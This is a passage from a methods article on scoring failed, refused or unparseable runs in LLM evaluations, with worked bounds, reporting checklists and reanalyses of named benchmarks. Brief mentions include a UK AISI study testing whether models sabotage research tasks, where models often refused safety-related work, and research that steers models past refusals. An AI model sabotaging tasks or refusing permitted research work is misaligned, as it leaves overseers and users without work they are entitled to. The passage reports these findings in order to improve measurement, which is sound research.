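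Failure rates can also differ between settings of the same model. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models choose between two options in situations where safety conflicts with getting a task done. Gemini failed to choose in 0.20% of cases with its usual settings and in 44.51% with a limit on its thinking. The other six configurations failed in fewer than 5% of cases. *ManagerBench* counts a missing choice as an error, since a safe option is always available, and advises caution with the results for the limited version.

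### Uneven failures and unseen answers

Researchers sometimes exclude replies that they can still read, so they can test directly how the exclusion affects their results. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini model bad advice, either as examples of earlier answers or as documents to consult, and then asked it unrelated questions. A second model scored each reply for harmfulness and coherence, and an incoherent reply could not count as harmful.

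Liu and colleagues did not count incoherent replies as harmful but kept them in the total, so each condition was measured over all its runs. Harmful answers were 30.0 percentage points more common after examples than after documents for financial advice, and 31.6 points more common for advice about extreme sports. When incoherent replies could also count as harmful, the differences were 34.4 and 33.4 points. The coherence rule therefore excluded more harmful replies after examples than after documents, but the conclusion was the same either way.

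*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models before and after further training. It scores only coherent replies and, for some behaviours, excludes refusals, so training can change which items are scored. When the researchers used only items with scores for both versions of a model, the results had a correlation of 1.00 with the original ones across 752 comparisons. Unequal exclusions therefore did not drive the pattern of results. However, a correlation would not reveal a shift that affected all the comparisons equally, and the reanalysis left out items for which either version had no score.

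Most of the failed runs in the four main studies cannot be re-examined in this way. The counts show that the failures were uneven, but not that the missing answers would have differed from the readable ones. Llama might have described North Koreans and Americans in the same terms, and Sonnet 4.5 might have been perfectly consistent on the items it refused, had it answered them.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage research tasks. Human reviewers found no real sabotage, but Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help. How often they refused depended mainly on whether the research was about safety. The refused runs can't show whether the models would have sabotaged those tasks if they had agreed to do them.

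*Refusal Is Not Scored* mentions earlier research in which researchers steer a model past its refusals so they can score the underlying answer. This produces text where there was none, but the text comes from an altered model.

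## Deciding how a failed run counts, and reporting it

In Ali and colleagues' protein test, Claude Sonnet 5 detected 2.4% of the toxin stand-ins, or 83.2% if its refusals counted as warnings. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so researchers have to decide what a study is measuring before they decide how a failed run counts.

### Four rules applied to the same data

A researcher can exclude failed runs, score them as wrong, report them as a separate outcome, or rerun them and use the new replies.

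Suppose two models each answer 100 exam questions once. Model A gets 70 right and 15 wrong, and its other 15 runs fail, with six refusals, five malformed replies and four server errors. Model B gets 74 right and 26 wrong, with no failed runs. The researcher then reruns Model A's failures. Rerunning the four server errors gives three right answers and one wrong one. Rerunning the five malformed replies gives three right answers, one wrong one and another malformed reply. Model A refuses the same six questions.

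| Rule | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70 of 85, or 82.4% | 74% | A, by 8.4 points |
| Score as wrong | 70 of 100, or 70% | 74% | B, by 4 points |
| Outcome of its own | 70% right, 15% wrong, 15% no answer | 74% right, 26% wrong | B has more right, A has fewer wrong |
| Rerun, then score the rest as wrong | 76 of 100, or 76% | 74% | A, by 2 points |
| Rerun, then exclude the rest | 76 of 93, or 81.7% | 74% | A, by 7.7 points |

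The choice of rule changes Model A's score by up to 12.4 points and determines which model scores higher. Researchers who rerun failed runs also need a second rule for those that fail again.

### Matching the rule to the question

If researchers want to measure what a model knows, excluding unreadable replies makes sense because they are weak evidence of ignorance. But this assumes that the model would have done about as well on those questions as on the rest, which is doubtful if it ran out of tokens on the hard ones.

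When a study tests whether a whole system works, including the prompt and the parser, a failed run counts as a failure. Singh and colleagues' benchmark, for example, gives an invalid reply a score of zero. A refusal needs its own category in a study of what a model tends to do, because refusing is part of that behavior.

The cause of the failure matters too:

| Cause | What does the model know? | Does the system work? | What does the model tend to do? |
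|---|---|---|---|
| Server error or rate limit | rerun | score as wrong, if users would meet the same errors | rerun |
| Token limit too low | raise the limit and repeat all runs | score as wrong | raise the limit and repeat all runs |
| Clear answer in the wrong format | fix the parser | score as wrong, if the real application could not read it | fix the parser |
| No clear answer | exclude | score as wrong | outcome of its own |
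| Refusal or hedge | exclude, and report how many | score as wrong, unless declining is the right response | outcome of its own |

Reruns are mainly for errors unrelated to the answer, because retrying other failures can favour the answers that parse most easily.

One study may need two rules for replies without a readable choice. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tests whether models abstain when a multiple-choice question has no valid option. On the original questions, which have a correct option, the researchers count a completed reply without a readable choice as wrong. On the altered questions, they leave such replies out of the percentages and track them separately, since a garbled reply is not a decision to abstain.

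*norregel* (2026), a benchmark that asks models for figures in Norwegian law, sorts answers into correct, outdated, wrong and uninterpretable. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 827 uninterpretable answers, and all 30 in a random sample were refusals. If the researchers had scored these answers as wrong, Haiku would have appeared to misstate the law hundreds of times when it had probably declined to answer.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests 15 models on statistics exams and scores a missing reply as wrong even if an API error caused it. An API error is no evidence about statistical reasoning, which the study is meant to measure, though a student who relies on the system would agree with this scoring. The paper does report how often each model gave no answer.

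### Excluding replies because the model was at fault

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) gave 53 models simple tasks such as adding or sorting numbers. Their parser failed on 1.3% of replies. In 47% of these failures the model gave several contradictory answers, in 31% the answer was buried in thousands of tokens, and in 22% the model produced output such as one character repeated endlessly. The researchers call these failures "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations" and conclude that they can exclude them when calculating accuracy.

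The same premise supports counting these replies as wrong. Excluding a reply is easiest to justify when the parser is at fault, because counting it as wrong would penalize the model for an error it did not make. But a model that gives two different sums for one list has not solved the problem. It is less clear how to count replies with buried answers, since a person might find a correct answer in them.

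Excluding failed runs also hides part of the effect being studied. The study tests whether models do worse when they write too much, and 53% of the failures are extreme cases of writing too much, either buried answers or endless repetition.

The effect on the average score is small. A model that is right in 80% of all replies would score 81.1% if 1.3% of replies were dropped. The parser's checks could matter far more. According to the paper, the parser accepts a sorted list only if the numbers are in the right order, and a division result only if it is close to the true value. Wrongly sorted lists would count as unparseable, and if the researchers excluded them, every model would score 100% on sorting.

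They may not have excluded such replies in practice. Unlike the text, the paper's pseudocode adds every reply to the total, whether or not the parser found an answer, which amounts to scoring failures as wrong.

*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, similarly treats unparseable replies as real behaviour. Four replies from Claude Fable 5 and two from Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not parse. The researchers therefore reported these replies and did not rerun them, but they excluded them from the scores. They also reported that counting the failures as wrong would lower Fable 5 from 82.2% to 81.0% and Sonnet 5.5 from 74.3% to 73.7%.

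### When scoring a failure as wrong measures formatting

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) provides the best argument against scoring failures as wrong. One of its tests compares a model's answers with and without a wrong hint. A strict parser marked 154 of 400 answers as correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, so the hint appeared to lower accuracy by 38.5 percentage points.

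The researchers then read the replies. Every answer marked wrong was correct but was followed by a source marker that the prompt had asked for and the parser had kept as part of the answer. When they deleted the marker and ran the same parser again, all 800 answers were correct. The hint had changed how often the model added the marker but had no effect on accuracy.

Excluding the replies with a marker would have avoided the false effect, but it would have left 154 replies in one condition and none in the other. Fixing the parser was better than either rule. Exclusion is more useful when nobody can recover an answer, for example because the researcher did not save the raw text.

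Scoring unreadable replies as errors can also distort a comparison between models. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) used this scoring when it had models sort scanned documents into sixteen categories. The researchers point out that it mixes the ability to classify with the ability to follow instructions. It lowered Mistral 7B's score much more than gpt-oss-20b's, because Mistral gave unreadable replies for 2,771 of the 38,377 documents (7.2%) and gpt-oss for only 9.

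### Choosing the rule before seeing the results

An honest researcher could defend any of the rules in the two-model example. But someone who has already seen the results and hopes Model A will win may find the case for exclusion more convincing than it is.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices can matter. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and several versions of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models tested, which are now old, led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Of the real differences, 68.3% could come out significant in the wrong direction.

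Baumann and colleagues include how a model's output is converted into a category among the choices that can cause this. But their main figures come from varying models and prompts, so they do not isolate the effect of how failed runs are treated. The risk was highest for results close to the significance threshold, where even a few failed runs could change the conclusion.

This happened in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new survey questions in place of 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area. They preregistered the predictions by depositing them with a fixed analysis plan before the real survey began. They later found that their code had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. On two of these, it had discarded answers that named the respondent's own jurisdiction, so whether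 an answer was kept depended on its content.

They then parsed the stored replies again. One test was whether the simulation could predict which questions would divide full-time workers from unemployed people. The correlation rose from 0.43 (*p* = 0.026) to 0.57 (*p* = 0.003). The threshold for *p* was 0.01, so this changed the test from a fail to a pass. The other five main tests passed or failed as before. Bafna and colleagues report both versions and explain the error, so readers can see which finding depends on the correction.

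Researchers can't plan for every odd reply. In *norregel*, 9 of 30 sampled uninterpretable answers from the small model NB-Llama 8B contained a value in a format that the scorer could not read. The researchers wrote a more tolerant parser, which recovered 113 of that model's 604 uninterpretable answers, but they labelled the new scores exploratory and left the preregistered ones in place. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), the researchers added parsing rules after seeing the formats of the replies. They applied the final rules to every model, and the parser had no access to the human answers that the models were supposed to match, which makes it harder to adjust the parser towards a desired result.

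A plan should state how a failed run will be counted for each cause of failure, how many retries are allowed, and what share of a condition's runs can fail before the condition is too incomplete to interpret. It should also name a second counting rule for checking the main result.

### Comparing results under more than one rule

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* shows that such a check can be reported briefly. The researchers repeated every comparison after removing any document for which at least one of three prompts had given an unreadable reply, so that all three prompts covered the same documents. Mistral's accuracy rose by about three points on each prompt, but no comparison between prompts changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. Temkit also repeated the main analysis without Claude Opus 4.6, which had 22.3% unreadable replies, and got the same effect size to two decimal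 places.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, analysed their data in 48 ways. They had 20 models choose between two defensible actions in everyday scenarios, ranked the models by the values their choices reflected, and checked whether the ranking stayed the same when the topic or the model's role changed. They measured how well the rankings matched with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when they are identical and lower when they differ.

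To produce the 48 versions, the researchers either excluded failed runs or filled them in with the model's most common answer to the same scenario. They also kept or removed a duplicated scenario, averaged by scenario or over all replies, and kept or dropped scenarios with fewer than five valid runs. Filling in the failed runs changed *W* by at most 0.0051, and varying the other choices changed it by at most 0.025.

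This test is weaker than it appears from the number 48. A model's repeated answers to one scenario nearly always agreed, so adding more copies of the most common answer could hardly change its average. The method also could not fill in runs for a scenario if the model had no valid run on it. In English, 2,658 runs failed, but the researchers filled in only 1,518. The remaining 1,140 match the total from the 38 cases in which a model failed all 30 runs of a scenario. About 43% of the failed English runs therefore stayed out of the analysis under both rules.

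A second rule for counting failures is useful when it makes a different assumption about the missing answers. On a test of knowledge, researchers can score failures as wrong in one analysis and exclude them in another. Opinion questions have no wrong answers, so researchers can use the worst-case bounds in the next section instead.

### What to report

Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, provide a good model. They asked three models to answer a loneliness questionnaire as a younger or older adult in one of four European countries, or to estimate how such people would score. The design had 180 combinations of model, country, wording and task, with 50 scheduled runs each. They list what happened to every run:

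| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Valid | 8,911 |
| Malformed | 70 |
| Technical failure | 12 |
| Chose "prefer not to say" | 5 |
| Invalid values | 2 |
| Refusal | 0 |
| Total scheduled | 9,000 |

Only 1.0% of runs failed, but 30 of the 89 failures were in four of the 180 combinations. In all four, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered as an older adult under the same wording. Each had between 41 and 44 valid runs out of 50, and together they lost 15% of their runs.

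Before the main collection, Li and colleagues decided to report a confidence interval for a combination only if it had at least 45 valid runs. For the four combinations that fell short, they print and mark the estimates but withhold every interval that depends on them. They warn that the estimates may still be biased, because several of the malformed replies contained low loneliness scores.

Their strict parser rejected any reply with a code fence or extra text, even if the answer inside was usable. Results from a more lenient parser would have been helpful, though they would probably have differed little. If all the failed runs in those four combinations had contained the lowest possible score, DeepSeek's average for older adults would have fallen by less than 0.1 points in any country, on a scale from 3 to 9.

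Bafna and colleagues preregistered a much looser limit, keeping any question with at least 10% valid human answers and 10% valid simulated ones. A low limit makes some sense for the human answers, because the survey skips questions that do not apply to a person. For the simulated answers, it means a question with 128 valid replies out of 1,271 would be kept, even though the average of those replies could differ greatly from the average over all runs.

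A paper should report:

- the number of scheduled runs, used as the denominator for every failure rate
- the number of failed runs by cause, for each model and condition
- the rule for each cause, and when the researchers chose it
- the parser code, including any repairs and later changes
- the number of retries, the failures that triggered them and the results of the first attempts
- the main result under at least two rules

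These counts should include models and items that the researchers dropped altogether. *AusClinBench* leaves two models off its leaderboard. Every call to Gemma 4 31B failed, and 67 of Qwen 3.8 27B's 284 replies were empty. The paper names both models, but a reader who sees only the leaderboard would miss the ones with the most failures.

The rule can also change partway through an analysis. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), a study of the test Humanity's Last Exam, first treated the 8.2% of replies that did not parse as missing data. After the researchers narrowed the data to 29 models and 428 questions, 90 answers were still missing, and they scored these as wrong. They report both steps, which readers need to know to interpret the scores.

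### What the guidelines ask for

The main checklist for behavioural science covers only part of this. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) lists 14 items, each approved by at least two thirds of an expert panel. One item is a description of relevant post-processing, such as filtering for format mismatches. Others cover the token limit, the number of runs and the code for the calls.

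No item covers how many runs failed, why they failed or which total the percentages are based on. An author could satisfy the item on post-processing with the sentence "We removed replies in the wrong format", whether they had removed 0.1% or 30% of the data. The eight optional items do not cover failures either. Feuerriegel and colleagues plan to keep updating the checklist, so they could add a table of failed runs.

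Researchers can report what happened to their scheduled runs with a flow diagram like the one in CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials. That diagram shows how many patients entered each group, how many dropped out and why, and how many the analysis covers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also takes inspiration from CONSORT for its checklist. Psychologists could record their rule for failed runs in the preregistration template from *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025).

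### A checklist for judging a paper

1. Find the number of scheduled runs, or calculate it from the design. If the valid and failed runs do not add up to it, some runs are unaccounted for.
2. Look for failure rates by model and condition. A low overall rate can hide one condition that lost many runs.
3. Check whether the researchers dropped whole models or items because they failed too often.
4. Identify the rule for failed runs and compare it with the claim. A score that excludes refusals does not show how well a system works for its users.
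5. Check whether the researchers chose the rule and the parser before they saw the results.
6. If almost no runs failed, look for retries and ask what happened on the first attempts.
7. See whether the main result holds under a second rule. If the paper gives the counts, you can often calculate this yourself.
8. Check whether the raw replies are available, because without them nobody can test the parser.

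## Testing, bounding and correcting for missing runs

Researchers can test one other assumption about the missing answers by counting failed runs under a second rule. They can also calculate the most that any assumption could change the result, and then recover some of the missing answers.

In the example with the invented quotations, 200 runs with the instruction to check quotations failed, and 80 of the 800 valid runs contained an invented quotation. In the control condition, 20 runs failed, and 157 of the 980 valid runs contained one. The instruction appears to lower the rate by 6.0 percentage points, although it has no effect.

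### Where the failures fell

The researcher first tabulates the failed runs by condition, model and item, and by combinations of these. A chi-squared test then compares the counts with those expected if every condition had the same failure rate. In the example, 220 of 2,000 runs failed, so equal rates would mean 110 failed and 890 valid runs in each condition:

    (200 − 110)²/110 + (20 − 110)²/110 + (800 − 890)²/890 + (980 − 890)²/890 = 165.5

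With two conditions, equal rates would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so these rates clearly differ. With four conditions the threshold is 7.81.

The test assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one item often fail together, so the test produces significant results too often. If every item runs under both conditions, a permutation test avoids the problem. The researcher randomly swaps or keeps the two condition labels for each item, then recalculates the overall difference in failure rates. After several thousand rounds, the *p*-value is the share of rounds with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

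A small study can miss a real difference in failure rates. If 8 of 100 runs fail in one condition and 3 of 100 in the other, the chi-squared value is only 2.4, but a five-point gap can matter.

### What no test can show

Even equal failure rates don't show that failures are unrelated to the missing answers. Here are two possible explanations for the 200 failed runs in the instruction condition:

| | Failed runs with an invented quotation | Failed runs without one | Chance of failure with an invented quotation | Chance of failure without one | True rate |
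|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure unrelated to the answer | 20 | 180 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Failure related to the answer | 80 | 120 | 50% | 14% | 16% |

In both cases, the researcher has the same 80 positive runs, 720 negative runs and 200 blanks, so any test gives the same result.

More elaborate models have the same problem. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any statistical model in which failure depends on the unseen answer, there is another that fits the observed data exactly as well and in which failure does not depend on it. They split the original model into a part that describes the observed data and a part that predicts the missing answers from the observed data. Only the first part affects the fit, so they can keep it and replace the second. The two models differ only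 in what they predict for the missing answers.

Some published tests are meant to detect answers that are missing not at random. According to Molenberghs and colleagues, such a test is valid only within a particular family of models, and researchers cannot confirm from the data alone that the family is the right one.

### Worst-case bounds

The researcher can't recover the missing answers from the data but can fill them in with the most extreme values possible. In the instruction condition, the rate of invented quotations is 8% (80 of 1,000) at the lowest, if no failed run would have contained one, and 28% (280 of 1,000) at the highest, if every failed run would have.

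In general, if a share *f* of runs failed, the valid runs have the mean *v*, and answers can range from *L* to *U*:

    lowest mean  = (1 − f) × v + f × L
    highest mean = (1 − f) × v + f × U
    width        = f × (U − L)

For a yes-or-no outcome, *U* − *L* is 1, so the width equals the failure share. On a rating scale with *M* levels, the width is *M* − 1 times the failure share, as *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes. If 10% of ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 are missing, the bounds on the average are 0.6 points apart.

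For a difference between conditions, the researcher combines the lowest value on one side with the highest on the other:

| | Instruction | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest difference | 8.0% | 17.7% | −9.7 points |
| Highest difference | 28.0% | 15.7% | +12.3 points |

The bounds are 22 points apart, which is the sum of the two failure shares (20% and 2%). Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, derive this result for experiments in general and point out that the bounds can't be narrowed without further assumptions. The same approach gave the wide range for Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement score in JudgeSense.

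The bounds do not include sampling error. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors accounts for it and here gives a range of −12.1 to +15.3 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is unnecessary when the bounds are this far apart, because the true value can't be close to both ends at once. A larger study would reduce the sampling error but not the 22-point gap between the original bounds.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions that Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often too conservative. The bounds are more useful for hosted models, which often fail in fewer than 1% of runs. If two conditions each lose 0.5% of their runs, the bounds on the difference between them are only one percentage point apart.

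Sorting failures by cause can narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection. If those cases are a random sample of everyone, only the other missing results need to be assigned extreme values. Similarly, if 50 of the 200 failed LLM runs had been random server errors, the researcher could set them aside and calculate the bounds from the other 950 runs. The range would be 8.4% (80/950) to 24.2% (230/950), instead of 8% to 28%.

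### The tipping point

Bounds that include zero show that the missing answers could overturn a result, but not how unusual those answers would have to be. A tipping-point analysis calculates how wrong the researchers' assumption about the missing answers would have to be to change the conclusion. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which deals with questionnaires that patients fill in about their own health, recommends this analysis because nobody can identify the true cause of missing answers from the data.

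In the example, let *m* be the rate of invented quotations in the failed instruction runs, and leave the control at 16.0%. The difference disappears when

    0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × m = 16.0%
    m = (16.0% − 8.0%) / 0.2 = 40%

The result stops being statistically significant sooner, when about 25% of the failed runs contain an invented quotation.

Whether 40% is plausible depends on why the runs failed. It is four times the rate among the valid runs, which would be surprising if a server crash had caused the failures. But here the model tends to run out of tokens while searching for a quotation that isn't in the article, so a much higher rate among the failed runs is easy to believe.

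When failed runs in both conditions could differ from the valid ones, a grid shows the results. The columns give the rate in the control's failed runs:

| Rate in failed instruction runs | Control: 0% | Control: 16% | Control: 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.7 | −6.0 | −7.7 |
| 25% | −2.7 | −3.0 | −4.7 |
| 40% | +0.3 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| 60% | +4.3 | +4.0 | +2.3 |

The control lost only 2% of its runs, so even extreme assumptions about them change the result by at most two points. The 200 failed instruction runs are the ones worth investigating. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* notes that a grid like this often shows the tipping point without a separate calculation.

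Coppock and colleagues use a single number for the same purpose: δ, the share of missing answers assumed to take the extreme value. They assume the rest resemble the observed answers. Setting δ to 0 gives the same result as dropping the failures, and setting it to 1 gives the worst case. In the example, the difference reaches zero when a third of the failed runs take the extreme value (δ = 0.33).

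### Reading a sample of the failed replies

If the pipeline saved the raw text, the researcher can often check it instead of making assumptions about the missing runs. Coppock and colleagues trace the idea of following up missing cases to a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz on postal surveys, in which interviewers contacted a random sample of the people who had not replied.

Suppose the researcher draws 50 of the 200 failed replies at random and reads them, and 20 contain an invented quotation. That suggests a rate of 40% in the failed runs. The two groups are then combined according to their size:

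    0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

The standard error has to reflect the small number of replies read. With *n* scheduled runs, *k* replies read, and rates *v* and *m* in the valid and failed runs, the formula from Coppock and colleagues becomes:

    variance = (1 − f) × v(1 − v)/n + f² × m(1 − m)/k + f(1 − f) × (m − v)²/n
             = 0.000072 + 0.000192 + 0.000014 = 0.000278

The square root is 0.0167, or about 1.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from 12.7% to 19.3%. It includes the true rate of 16%, which the interval from the valid runs alone missed. The difference from the control is now 0.0 points, with an interval of about −4 to +4.

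More than two thirds of the variance comes from the 50 replies. Reading all 200 would lower the standard error to 1.2 points.

Some replies may break off before a reader can tell whether they contain an invented quotation. If 18 of the 50 sampled failures contain one, 27 do not and five are unclear, the rate in the failed runs is between 36% and 46%, and the overall rate is between 15.2% and 17.2%. These bounds are two points apart instead of 20 because only a tenth of the sampled failures remain unknown.

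The sample has to be random within each condition. Choosing the replies that are easiest to read would reintroduce selection bias, since those replies may resemble the valid ones.

Rerunning failed calls cannot replace reading the failed replies. Coppock and colleagues assume that a second attempt to collect an answer gives the same answer as the first would have, but a new call draws a new reply, which may differ from the lost one. In the earlier example, a model chooses A and B equally often on one item, and half of its B replies fail. Reading the failed replies shows that they are all B, which gives the correct share of 50% for A. If the researcher instead reruns those calls with a perfect parser, half return A, and the combined estimate for A is 62.5%.

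When researchers use a model to measure something, such as the topic of a text, a person can read the original texts instead of the model's replies. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, recommend labelling a small sample by hand and using it to correct the model's errors. They found that without such a sample, the choice of model or prompt could change the size, sign and significance of an estimate. Their method assumes that replies have already been turned into labels. Researchers should therefore draw the sample from all texts scheduled for labelling, including those for which the model returned no label.

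### Weighting, imputation and trimming

If the failed replies contain nothing to read, other methods can use the recorded data, but each depends on an assumption about the failures.

| Method | Assumption | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | failure depends only on recorded variables, and every kind of run is sometimes valid | items that always fail; failures that depend on the answer |
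| Multiple imputation | failure depends only on recorded variables, and the model for predicting answers is right | failures that depend on the answer |
| Trimming bounds | the condition changes validity in one direction only | missing answers for runs that are not valid under both conditions |

To weight the valid runs, the researcher estimates each run's probability of being valid from variables such as the item, its length and the language, then gives each valid run a weight of one divided by that probability. In the earlier example where half the runs on harsh comments failed, each valid run on a harsh comment counts twice, which restores the true share of 50%. However, if only 2% of a group's runs are valid, each valid one counts 50 times, and a few odd replies can dominate the result.

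Weighting may also change an estimate little or not at all. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a simulated example in which patients who responded differed from non-responders, yet the weighted and unweighted estimates were almost identical. The paper warns that such agreement does not prove that the answers are missing at random. In the quotation study, weighting by a variable unrelated to invented quotations would give 10% again.

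In multiple imputation, a statistical model predicts each missing answer from the recorded variables, with random variation. The researcher does this several times, analyses each completed table and averages the results. Suppose five tables for the instruction condition give 12.0%, 12.9%, 12.4%, 13.3% and 12.4%, for an average of 12.6%. The variance of this estimate is the average variance within the tables plus (1 + 1/5) times the variance between them. Including the variance between tables raises the standard error from 1.0 to 1.2 points. The increase reflects some of the uncertainty about the missing answers, which filling them in only once would leave out.

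If long articles cause both more failures and more invented quotations, a researcher who recorded article length could arrive at an estimate of 12.6%. This is closer to the true value than 10%, but still too low, because failures also depend on whether the reply contains an invented quotation.

Some methods allow failure to depend on the missing answer. *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* groups them into selection models, which describe how the chance of failure depends on the answer, and pattern-mixture models, which describe valid and missing answers separately. Selection models usually need a variable that affects whether a value is missing but not the value itself. Such variables are rare in surveys, but a researcher using an LLM can create one by assigning token limits at random. A higher limit reduces truncation and should not affect the answer, as long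 as the limit isn't in the model's input.

Lee (2008) introduced trimming bounds in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, a study of the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Wages are known only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had a job. Four years after the start, worst-case bounds on the programme's effect on wages ran from about −75% to +80%. With trimming, Lee could rule out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%.

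Lee assumes that the condition can only push cases in one direction. For the quotation example, this means that any run that is valid with the instruction would also have been valid without it. The 800 valid instruction runs then correspond to 800 of the 980 valid control runs, and the other 180 would have failed with the instruction. Nobody knows which 180 they are, so the researcher removes them in the two most extreme ways:

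- If none of the 180 contains an invented quotation, the control's rate is 157 of 800, or 19.6%, and the difference is −9.6 points.
- If they include all 157 invented quotations, the rate is zero and the difference is +10.0 points.

This is hardly better than the worst-case bounds, because the researcher has to remove more control runs than there are control runs with an invented quotation. Trimming works much better when both conditions lose many runs at similar rates. If the control had 820 valid runs, 131 of them with an invented quotation, the researcher would remove only 20 control runs. The difference would then lie between −6.4 and −3.9 points, compared with worst-case bounds of −23.1 and +14.9.

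The narrower result covers only runs that are valid under both conditions, which *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) calls "always-takers". The assumption is also demanding because it has to hold for every case, as *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) points out. It does not hold if each prompt causes failures on different comments. Even the 20 server errors in the control cast doubt on it, since the same runs might have succeeded with the instruction.

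Lee calls the assumption fundamentally untestable for people, who experience only one condition, but a researcher studying a model can at least run each item several times under both. If some items fail more often with the instruction and others more often without it, the assumption is wrong. *Generalizing trimming bounds for endogenously missing outcome data using random forests* relaxes the assumption and uses recorded variables to narrow the bounds.

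### The methods applied to AMEL

AMEL, the study of how earlier verdicts in a conversation affect the next one, illustrates these methods with real data. About 7% of Temkit's responses were unreadable, and the rate was higher for items shown alone (the baseline) than for those shown after a conversation history.

The chi-squared value for this difference is 96.58, far above the threshold of 7.81. If all ten runs of each version of an item always succeeded or failed together, the value would be a tenth as large (9.7), still above the threshold.

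Most of the unreadable replies came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. Temkit attributes most of the difference between conditions to Opus, but it also reports that Opus's rate of unreadable replies did not vary significantly between conditions, so Opus can't explain much of the difference. Temkit checked the main result without Opus, but leaving out Qwen3 30B, which had more unreadable replies, would be a more useful check.

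The main outcome is a bias score, defined as the share of replies with a target answer after a history minus the share at baseline. The target is "yes" after mostly positive histories and "no" after negative or balanced ones. The average score is −5.4 percentage points. Dividing this average by the standard deviation of the scores gives the effect size, *d* = −0.17.

Temkit interprets the minus sign as a shift towards "no", but the formula implies the opposite. "No" became 11.3 points less common after negative histories and 10.1 points less common after balanced ones. "Yes" became 5.3 points more common after positive histories. The bounds are the same under either interpretation.

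| Analysis | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Original parser, before DeepSeek was added | −0.14 |
| Revised parser, same replies | −0.17 |
| Revised parser, all twelve models | −0.17 |
| Without Opus 4.6 | −0.17 |
| Unreadable replies filled in to shrink the effect | −0.025 |
| Unreadable replies filled in to enlarge the effect | −0.32 |

The original parser favoured "no". It had 12 patterns for "no" and 10 for "yes", and the "no" patterns were broader. The word "avoid" was enough for a "no", while a "yes" required a phrase such as "this is a healthy". The parser also checked for "no" first, so it usually classified mixed replies as "no". The revised parser has corresponding patterns for both answers, counts the matches for each and returns nothing if they tie.

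Revising the parser changed 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes", about 2% of the total at the time, but lowered the unreadable rate only from 8.32% to 7.85%. The failure rate alone would have given little reason to worry about the parser, yet correcting the parser changed the effect size by 0.03, more than dropping all of Opus's replies did. The old parser probably missed more "yes" answers after the histories than at baseline. Temkit believes it missed them mainly at baseline, but by the formula, that would have made the average score more negative.

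Temkit calculated the bounds by filling in the unreadable replies in the two most extreme ways. The paper's descriptions of the two versions appear to be swapped, because the one meant to shrink the effect would make a negative score more negative. The published range of −0.32 to −0.025 excludes zero, and Temkit concludes that the unreadable replies could not reverse the sign of the effect.

That range probably doesn't cover every unreadable reply. It uses the same 8,387 combinations of item, model and history as the main analysis, which suggests that it excludes combinations with no readable reply. The failure shares are 9.7% at baseline and about 6.9% after a history, so full worst-case bounds should be about 16.6 points apart. The published rates imply bounds of roughly −14 and +3 points, a range that includes zero.

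Temkit argues that neither extreme is plausible, because every unreadable reply would have to push the result in the same direction. A tipping-point calculation supports this. To cancel the average shift of 5.4 points, the answers in unreadable replies would have to differ from the readable ones by about 33 points, in opposite directions at baseline and after a history. Many of the unreadable replies are hedges, and hedges on the same items seem more likely to lean the same way both times. A 33-point gap in the same direction both times would move the result by less than one point.

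The sign of the effect is therefore probably right, but its size is less certain. For Qwen3 30B, the size even depends on which duplicate replies are kept. After the disk filled up, two copies of a script ran at the same time and produced 2,186 duplicates. Keeping the first reply of each pair gives an effect of +0.10, and keeping the last gives +0.22.

Temkit has published all the replies, so anyone could read a random sample of the unparseable ones from each condition. Some may contain a verdict that the parser missed. Any that are hedges have no "yes" or "no" to recover, but counting them as a third outcome would show whether conversation histories make models hedge less.
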